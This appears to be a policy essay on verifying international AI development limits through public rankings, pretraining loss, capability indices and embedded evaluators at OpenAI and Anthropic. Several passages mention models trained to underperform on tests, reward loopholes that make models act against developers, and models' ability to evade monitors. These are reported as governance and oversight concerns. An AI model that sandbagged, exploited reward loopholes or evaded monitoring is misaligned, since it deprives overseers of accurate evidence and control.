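The Qwen model also uses a lot of compute after training. It runs at its highest effort setting by default, and *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes a 21-minute wait for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The model produced 22,276 tokens of reasoning before the 3,223 tokens of the answer. By November, the Qwen model scored 20 on version 5 of the Index at the highest setting, but only 10 with reasoning switched off (Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*). DeepSeek V4 Pro's August version scored 23 on a slightly earlier edition of version 5, so the small model had stayed fairly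 close on the harder tests.

### One training run, two very different scores

Claude Opus 5.5 shows the effect of effort settings even more clearly, because its training is identical at every setting. On version 5, it scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. That 23-point spread is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and the best open-weight model. Anyone who thought the two scores came from separate models would wrongly look for a second training run.

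The difference came entirely from using more compute at run time. Artificial Analysis reports that each task cost an average of $0.98 at low effort and $10.04 at maximum. The effect also depends on the test. From low to maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on version 4.3 and 29 on version 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 and 20.

A monitor could reduce this problem by comparing models at similar cost, but would still learn little about training. GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort costs $1.27 a task and scores 55, about 20 points more than Opus 5.5 scores at a slightly lower cost. That gap may not reflect a difference in training, because prices include profit margins and one company may have made its model cheaper to run.

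### When capability itself is the concern

A score is weak evidence that a developer broke a compute limit, but if a developer declares only 10^23 FLOP and matches a model trained with 10^26 FLOP within a few months, the other parties can reasonably ask how. Better data, distillation or a new kind of post-training might explain the score, and the developer should have records of it.

Parties that mainly fear what AI can do have less need to estimate training compute. A model that can break into a power grid is dangerous whether its training took 10^22 FLOP or 10^26, and the one trained with less compute is arguably worse because more people could make another. The tricks that distort the compute estimate don't make a genuine ability less real. If a model needs maximum effort to do something dangerous, the parties should test it at maximum effort. They would still have to test for the particular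 ability they fear instead of relying on an average score.

Scores could also help keep a compute limit up to date. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the limit must be lowered once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one. Inspectors would know how much compute declared runs actually used. If a declared 10^23 FLOP model reached a score that used to require 10^24 FLOP, they would have direct evidence that the limit had become too high.

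Scores also complement inspections by exposing surprisingly capable models trained on too few chips for inspectors to notice, provided that their developers release them.

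## Proposals to set development limits by a capability measure

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits compute as a stand-in for capability. In late 2026, two American companies began discussing a limit closer to capability itself. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. These proposals are not part of a treaty and are not binding.

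### How a model's loss is calculated

To measure a model's loss, a developer takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest of the calculation, which averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

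If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10% to three correct tokens, the terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the "log-perplexity" on OpenAI's chart is the loss.

Pachocki thinks this simple number is closely tied to intelligence. In his view, a model gets most of its intelligence from being trained to predict a huge body of data, and developers' other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. A model that can predict the next line of a difficult program has probably learned something about how the program works.

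OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. A model would have a loss of 0.99 if it gave every correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.8 if that probability were 45%.

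Most of that fall is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for the testing organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about eight months at the new pace and four and a half years at the old one.

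The bend in the curve could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its code sample is small. Developers have also been training models on more code, which could lower the loss on code faster than it improves anything else. Mowshowitz also mentions a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026.

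### The case for common limits

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit and the next milestone. He doesn't give a value or a starting date for the first limit, or say who would judge whether a developer had met the milestone.

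Loss appeals to a monitor mainly because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so a loss limit, unlike a compute limit, wouldn't loosen as those methods improved. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

Anthropic's disclosure of its training compute strengthens this argument. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that outsiders had assumed much higher figures. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would therefore not have restricted most of these models. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important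 resource in AI development.

A developer can also measure loss during pretraining and stop before crossing a limit, whereas a leaderboard can rank only a finished model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can measure loss on the same text for years, so a monitor wouldn't have to deal with frequent revisions like the nine versions of the Intelligence Index that took effect in 2026.

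Pachocki acknowledges four problems with loss as a measure. It is hard to compare across companies, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous skill, and loss doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low loss can go, since some text is impossible to predict.

### Equal loss, very different scores

Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing the loss of its base model. To show this, he combined OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a common scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures. The last column adds public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* as a check on Anthropic's scores.

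| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is about 17 months of progress at the pace Epoch measured up to the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 12 points lower than o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

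The public scores are within three points of Anthropic's own, and Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have picked scores that suit its argument. A model's loss therefore gives, at best, a rough minimum for how capable a developer can make it.

The same problem appears over a longer period. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 scores 152 on Epoch's index, 26 points more than the original GPT-4. The acceleration that Epoch found in April 2024 came nearly two years before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, so a monitor who followed only the loss would have missed it.

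But Kaplan's examples come from an unusual period, because reasoning models arrived between GPT-4o and o3 and brought a one-off jump in scores. Claude 3.5 and 3.6, neither of which was a reasoning model, differed by only three points. His figures are strong evidence that a loss limit can fail badly, but they probably overstate how much reinforcement learning adds in an ordinary year.

### How much progress a loss limit would allow

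A better estimate for ordinary years comes from Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted on 30 November 2026. He used only reasoning models, which keeps their arrival from distorting the result. His 19 open-weight models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Because their base models were public, he could measure the losses himself, on text written after all of them had been trained. He then fitted the formula

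score = a + b × loss + c × release date

to scores from Epoch's index. Here c is the number of points that models gain each year if their loss stays the same. Ivanov's estimate is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast. The interval for that percentage runs from 35% to 75%.

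If the result holds for closed models, a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at most. After two years, the best models would have gained about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov notes that halving the pace is better than nothing and might be the right amount of slowing.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for closed models under a cap. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would spend more on reinforcement learning, so progress might be faster than he estimates. It might also be slower, because the yearly gain of 6.9 points includes everything that changed with time, and some of it may have come from distilling stronger closed models, which the cap would also hold back. With only 19 models, the formula can't separate these causes. Ivanov's work does ease the doubt about OpenAI's code sample, since he got much the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other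 data.

His estimate would matter to anyone using public rankings to check compliance with a loss limit. Even if every developer obeyed, their scores on Epoch's index might rise by five to nine points a year, so a rise would be evidence of cheating only if it were much faster.

### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily raise its model's reported loss, for example by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing it. Its loss is infinite because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be extremely capable.

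An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a developer could still cheat with a smaller increase. Suppose it trained its model to give an unimportant 1% of tokens a probability of 0.1% instead of 40%. The loss on each of those tokens would rise from 0.92 to 6.91, and the average loss over all tokens would rise by about 0.06. That is twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the model would be no worse at work that didn't need those tokens.

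Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch most such tricks by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability, as training did for the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. Some cases would be hard to judge, because a developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could worsen its loss on next-token prediction.

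### Pushing effort into riskier training

Kaplan also fears that a cap could lead developers to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model act against its developers' intentions. If the scoring in a practice environment has a loophole, training rewards the model for exploiting it. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence linking faulty ones to some recent incidents.

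This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki's proposal also includes "other measurements", so he and Kaplan may disagree less than the exchange suggests. How much they disagree depends largely on whether those measurements would restrict reinforcement learning, which Pachocki hasn't specified.

Developers could also use the waiting time to find better pretraining methods, as Lorica notes. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused discoveries would pile up. Someone could steal them, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose and quickly return to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues also think today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter models despite the cap. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay would provide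 more time, and companies could add further limits later.

Larsen and Romeo Dean propose a different approach in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), in which companies would move compute away from improving capabilities. In their example, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. This would slow reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but auditors would have to check what every large group of chips was doing. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough against companies that want to cheat, though they think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

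### The measures Kaplan would combine

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three other measures:

- the model's overall capability after all its training, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A capability index would have shown that o3 was stronger than GPT-4.5. The evasion test addresses a different danger, since a model with a modest overall score could still be good at hiding what it does. The research measure is meant to warn of AI systems improving their successors with little human control, the outcome Kaplan most wants to avoid.

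Anthropic had already published some figures of this sort in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Kaplan's measures would also fit a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a fixed period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger ones.

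Using more measures makes cheating harder, because a trick that raises the loss won't lower the capability score. It also creates more room for dispute, since a developer might pass two of the four tests and fail the others. Kaplan's proposal would then need a rule for deciding whether the developer had to stop.

### How internal measures compare with public rankings

The table compares loss and internal capability scores with public rankings.

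| | Pretraining loss | Internal capability index | Public rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes it | The developer, or anyone if the base model is public | The developer | Arena, Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and others |
| Unreleased models | Included if the developer reports them | Included if the developer reports them | Mostly missing |
| Comparing companies | Needs the same text and an adjustment for tokens | Possible if they use the same tests | Possible |
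| Ways to cheat | Raise the loss artificially, or leave out a model | Choose easy or hard tests, weaken the model, or leave it out | Withhold the model or submit a weaker one |

The biggest advantage of the internal measures is that they cover unreleased models. OpenAI's chart includes a model it uses only internally, and the lowest point on Anthropic's curve is the most capable system its staff use. If reported honestly, an internal measure could remove delays like the 105 days by which public rankings trailed Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview.

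Outsiders currently have to take the companies' word for these figures. Kaplan wants auditors inside the companies to check them, but auditors may not be able to share the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but a rival government might not accept them without the evidence.

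Loss is hard to compare across companies because OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code as the test text and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, and its model appears to have reached the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

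Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy. Until the companies make this adjustment, even the slopes of their curves aren't directly comparable, because the number of tokens affects both the level of the loss and how fast it falls. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test text. Under a limit, developers would have little reason to train on that text secretly, because that would lower their loss and bring them closer to the limit.

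Public rankings already compare companies on the same tests, and no developer calculates its own score. But a party can keep its best model off a ranking without lying. Leaving that model out of a required internal report would be a clear violation, which an employee or auditor who knew about the model could expose.

In an agreement between the United States and China, loss would be unusually easy to check on the Chinese side. Anyone with enough computing equipment can use Ivanov's method to measure the loss of a Chinese open-weight model whose base model is public. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their base models private, so China would have to trust their figures or send someone to run the test.

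## How a ranking could be used and protected in an agreement

China would need American cooperation to check the pretraining loss of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but it can read a public ranking at any time. The parties to an agreement could use a ranking as shared background on AI progress, as a reason to question or inspect a developer, as a check on what developers declare, or as a legal limit. Errors and manipulation do roughly increasing damage from the first of these uses to the last.

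### Shared background

Governments deciding how long a pause can last, or whether a compute limit has become too loose, need a shared estimate of how fast AI is progressing. A ranking doesn't have to be very accurate to provide one. If it is wrong by two months, the parties review their limits two months early or late, but no one is accused of cheating.

Manipulation also matters less when the parties look at many developers together. If they follow the average Arena score of the ten best developers, a company that gained 40 points by testing 27 variants would raise that average by only four points. The same gain could easily change who is in first place, so the average is safer to follow than the record score.

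*Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that rival states could build confidence in each other by developing shared tests for military AI, including AI used in early-warning systems. It acknowledges that states might conceal systems that perform badly, or decline to take part to avoid revealing what they have. Rankings of commercial models partly avoid this problem because companies release models for their own reasons, but these rankings don't cover military systems.

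Opponents of an agreement can still use a ranking against it, even if the parties treat the ranking only as background. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on the history of arms control to warn that opponents can present any remaining uncertainty as proof that an agreement can't be verified. A politician who disliked an AI agreement could point to a leaderboard on the day a rival's company took first place. The parties could limit this risk by deciding in advance which edition of which index they will use and how large a change is worth discussing.

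### When a jump should prompt questions

A ranking could also trigger action against a particular developer. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer has broken the limit this year. If the developer has complied, its score still has a 20% chance of jumping suddenly because of a new method, a lucky variant or tuning. If it has broken the limit and released the resulting model, the chance is 50%. These numbers are invented, but 20% isn't especially pessimistic, since Ho and colleagues' method for spotting accelerations raised false alarms in 38% of their simulated steady trends.

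Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing a jump:

odds after = odds before × P(jump if violating) / P(jump if complying)

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. If every violator releases its model, the jump multiplies the odds by 50/20, or 2.5. They become 2.5 to 19, a probability of about 12%.

Now suppose that only one violator in five releases its model, and that the others show no jump. A violation then produces a jump only 10% of the time, half as often as compliance does. The odds of a violation fall to 0.5 to 19, a probability of about 2.6%, so the monitor should suspect the developer less after the jump than before it. This is because if most violators hide their best models, a developer that releases a strong one is more likely to be complying. With these numbers, a jump should raise suspicion only if more than 40% of violators release their models.

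A violator might also sell an ordinary public model while hiding a better one. If the public model jumped as often as an honest developer's, 26% of violations would come with a jump, and seeing a jump would raise the estimated probability that the developer is violating the agreement from 5% to only 6.4%. Under either assumption, a jump is weak evidence of a violation when most violators withhold their models.

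How much this matters depends on what the jump triggers. The table starts from the same 5% suspicion and assumes half of released violations produce a jump. It gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a jump would still raise suspicion to the level in the second column. Those levels are also invented, and the parties to a real agreement would have to negotiate them.

| Response | Suspicion needed | Highest false-alarm rate if all violators release | Highest false-alarm rate if one in five releases |
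|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer a question | 10% | 24% | 4.7% |
| Inspect a site | 50% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Declare a violation | 95% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a jump would justify only one response in the table, asking a question, and only if all violators release their models. The parties could reduce false alarms by reacting only to very large jumps. If such jumps appeared in 2% of compliant cases and 30% of violations where the model was released, one would raise the estimated probability of a violation to 44% if all violators release their models, and to 14% if one in five does. But the signal would miss 70% of violations in the first case and 94% in the second.

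The response to a jump also affects how many violators release their models. If every jump led to an inspection, violators would have more reason to hide their models, and some honest developers might delay releases. Both would make the ranking less informative. A question would disrupt an honest developer much less than an inspection, so it should have a smaller effect on what companies release. A jump should therefore lead to an inspection only when there is other evidence, such as unexplained electricity use.

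### Checking what developers declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already combines public information with official declarations. Its *Information collection and evaluation* lists information from the state, from the agency's own inspections and analysis, and from other sources, including open sources and third parties. The agency checks whether a state's declarations agree with one another and with its findings. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), at a US government laboratory in Oak Ridge, describe the IAEA's use of AI to search satellite images and publications for signs that a declaration is incomplete.

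An AI inspectorate could use rankings in a similar way. Each developer might declare the compute behind each model, any stronger model it learned from, and the score of its best model, released or not. Inspectors would look for public scores that didn't fit these declarations.

This check can catch a lie about compute only if the lie shifts a model's score by more than the margin of error. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a model trained with ten times its declared compute would be roughly eight months of ordinary progress ahead, and one trained with three times its declared compute would be about four months ahead. Epoch's range for a leading model can span more than five months, so inspectors might notice the tenfold lie but would probably miss the threefold one. If they did notice a lead, they would still find it hard to tell whether it came from undeclared compute or an unusually good training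 method.

A declaration about internal models may be easier to check. Suppose a developer declares in March that none of its models scores above 150 on Epoch's index, then releases one in April that scores 160. At the pace Epoch measured, a ten-point gain takes nearly eight months. The developer either had a model close to that level in March or improved it very quickly afterwards, and its training records should show which of these happened.

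A developer violating the agreement could hide the violation from a ranking by releasing only models that fit its false declaration. But it would also have to keep its chip records, its electricity use and what its employees say consistent with that declaration. A ranking is therefore most useful here as one of several records to check against each other.

The nuclear precedent also shows that this kind of judgement can cause disputes. The IAEA's "state-level concept" assesses a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one facility at a time. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020) describes a sometimes toxic debate over it, including challenges to the agency's objectivity. The IAEA has inspectors who can follow up a suspicious publication with a visit. An AI agency with only rankings would be more open to the charge that it was choosing evidence to suit one side.

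Parada and colleagues warn that AI-generated fakes could mislead the IAEA. A state could similarly buy leaderboard votes or forge test results to make a compliant developer in a rival state appear to have broken the agreement. Inspectors would therefore need to repeat a test with a surprising result themselves before asking the developer to explain it.

### A score as a legal limit

Using a ranking to prove a violation requires far fewer errors than using it as a reason to ask questions. In the table above, declaring a violation with 95% confidence requires a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 700, even if no violator hides its model. Nobody has shown that a public ranking can meet that standard. If the agreement set a maximum score, anyone could see when a model passed it, but revisions to the tests could move a model across that limit without any change in the model.

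A legal limit would also give governments a strong reason to pressure whoever calculates the scores. Governments put this kind of pressure on the World Bank over its annual Doing Business report, which ranked countries by the conditions they offered to businesses. Stevenson's *Out of Business* calls the report one of the Bank's flagship publications. Governments could improve their rank by cutting red tape or strengthening investors' rights.

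China was due to fall from 78th place to 85th in the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018*, but the published table kept it at 78th. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate how improper changes had got into the data. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) covers the changes to China's data and others affecting Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. According to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*, the changes to China's data appeared to result from two kinds of pressure from the Bank's leadership.

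Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the Bank paused the ranking in 2020 and ended it in September 2021. The pause came more than two years after the altered 2018 edition was published. An AI agreement that relied on altered scores could do a lot of damage in that time.

In China's case, the pressure came from inside an institution whose members include the countries it ranks, so nobody had to break into a computer or hire voters. An international testing agency that depended on American and Chinese money could face the same problem. Its members would want lower scores for their own developers rather than higher ones, and would have much more at stake than prestige.

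If the parties do want a score in the treaty text, they could attach a duty to it instead of a penalty. A developer whose model exceeded the score would have to open its training records to inspectors within a fixed time, and would violate the treaty only by refusing. A false alarm would then mean some extra work and some loss of privacy for an honest developer, and the parties wouldn't need to agree that the score proved anything.

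### Protecting the score

Several changes to public rankings could address the score inflation seen in 2025. Each would help with monitoring, but most were meant to stop developers from making their models look stronger than they are, not weaker.

Arena could publish the score of every variant a developer enters. A monitor would then know when a score was the best of 27 variants and could correct for luck. Under a capability limit, the monitor should look mainly at the highest score, since a violator might release its weakest variant. Forbidding developers to withdraw results would stop them from hiding a model that turned out to be too strong. Neither rule covers variants a developer tests only on its own computers. The rules might push more testing there, and monitors would then lose the early notice they can get from code-named models on Arena.

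Regularly replacing secret test questions limits the damage when some leak, but the tester has to do it gradually to keep scores comparable. With 300 questions, for example, it could replace 100 each round, so that consecutive rounds share 200. The tester could then use the shared questions to check whether the new ones were harder.

Keeping the questions secret makes it hard for a rival government to check the test. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among its best practices. Everyone could inspect the software that gives and marks the test, but not the current questions. Before using each question, the tester could also publish its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the question. After retiring the question, the tester would publish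 it in full so that anyone could check it against the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had changed the question, but not that the question was fair.

Testing through ordinary accounts, as Artificial Analysis does, helps catch a developer that gives testers a special model. Comparing the results of these hidden tests with official ones requires many questions. If an official test and a hidden one each used 400 different questions of equal difficulty, and the model got about half right, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points. A developer might also recognise a hidden test from its questions, even if the account looks ordinary.

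The secure chip areas that MIRI proposes, which are meant to keep even the chip's owner from reading or changing what runs there, would allow a stronger check that the tested and deployed models are the same. It could work as follows:

1. The inspectors and the developer agree on a test program, and both sides read its code.
2. The developer loads its model into the secure area, and the inspectors load their questions. Neither side sees what the other has loaded.
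3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the model and signs it with a secret key.
4. The servers that answer customers produce signed fingerprints too, and the inspectors check that they match.

MIRI acknowledges that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign a false fingerprint. The fingerprint would also have to cover the effort setting, the standing instructions and any safety filters.

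If a developer had trained its model to underperform on tests, the fingerprints would match but the score would be too low. To detect this, inspectors would need permission to train the model briefly inside the secure area, the method that worked best in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. They would also need chip and power records to look for a second, undeclared model.

Comparing several rankings is easier and needs nobody's permission. A model tuned for Arena's voters will probably not rise as much on the Intelligence Index, so a monitor could ignore jumps that appear in only one ranking. Suppose half of the false alarms in the earlier example, where the false-alarm rate was 20%, come from lawful breakthroughs that raise every ranking. Comparing more rankings could then reduce the rate to 10% at best. If all violators released their models and half of violations still raised every ranking,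 a jump across all of them would put the probability of a violation at about 21%, up from 12% but still far too low to declare one.

Comparing results across tests could also lead the parties to miss an important advance, because a model with one exceptional skill might jump on only one specialised test. For the abilities they fear most, the parties would have to investigate a jump on even a single good test.

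### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these safeguards improve tests of models that outsiders already know about. Someone has to look inside the company to find out about the others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this case for safety testing, arguing that a test of the finished model comes too late because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally, often long before release.

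In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR were getting access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

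METR had been studying Anthropic since August. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week assessment in which a small team examined training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

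A monitor who sees a jump in a ranking would want this kind of explanation. Outsiders could have seen Anthropic's scores rise faster, but they couldn't have ruled out a large increase in training compute without the company's internal records. Even with inside access, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

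Evaluators with access to a company's internal data can also check its declarations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared Anthropic's published report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two rival governments will find it harder to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold than a cooperative company and its chosen evaluator, who couldn't be sure themselves.

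They would also have to decide how much of the evidence to share. After METR published its assessment with most of the key evidence removed, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An American company that refused a friendly country's parliament would presumably be even less willing to show the evidence to Chinese officials.

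OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model and its training records.

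Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the terms that are most informative for an AI agreement. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, although its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public would therefore learn nothing from this pilot about internal-only models, which rankings already miss.

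OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to provide access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access isn't. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

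OpenAI designed the pilots to study safety, and they may do that well, so it would be unfair to judge them as treaty inspections. An inspector under an agreement would need different powers: to list every model and large training run, choose which ones to test, speak to employees privately, and report a suspected violation without the company's approval. The inspector could still keep training methods secret, because the other government would mainly need to know whether a model was over the limit.

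Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. It says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI except the use of OpenAI's computers and offices. The parties to an agreement could pay into a common fund several years in advance, so that no developer or government could cut the evaluators' budget over a finding it disliked.

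### Who would run the tests

Arena and Artificial Analysis are private companies based in the United States. China would have good reason to object if either company's scores could trigger an inspection there, and the United States would object to a Chinese ranking for the same reason. National testing bodies such as CAISI have more expertise in dangerous abilities but are even less neutral, because they are part of governments. Even an international agency, which might seem fairer, could be pressured to change its results. A 2021 investigation found that World Bank staff had changed data to raise China's place in the Doing Business 2018 ranking, under pressure from the Bank's leaders.

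Daley suggests a technical secretariat that both governments control. It would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with other evidence and request access when it found a discrepancy. A panel that both sides trusted could review sensitive methods in private and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Daley was writing about compute monitoring, but the same body could run capability tests.

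An agreement that used a ranking would need somewhere to run the tests. Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, where each could run computations without exposing its secrets. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about AI development in data centres, but could after a few years of serious work, including new monitoring hardware.

The two governments could also each write half of the test questions in secret. Both would then run older open-weight models on the two halves to check that they were equally hard. A government might leak its own questions to its developers so that they could train a model to fail them. But if an American model did much worse on the American questions than on the Chinese ones, the Chinese inspectors could ask about that gap. For each model's official score, the secretariat could count only the questions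 written by the other government.

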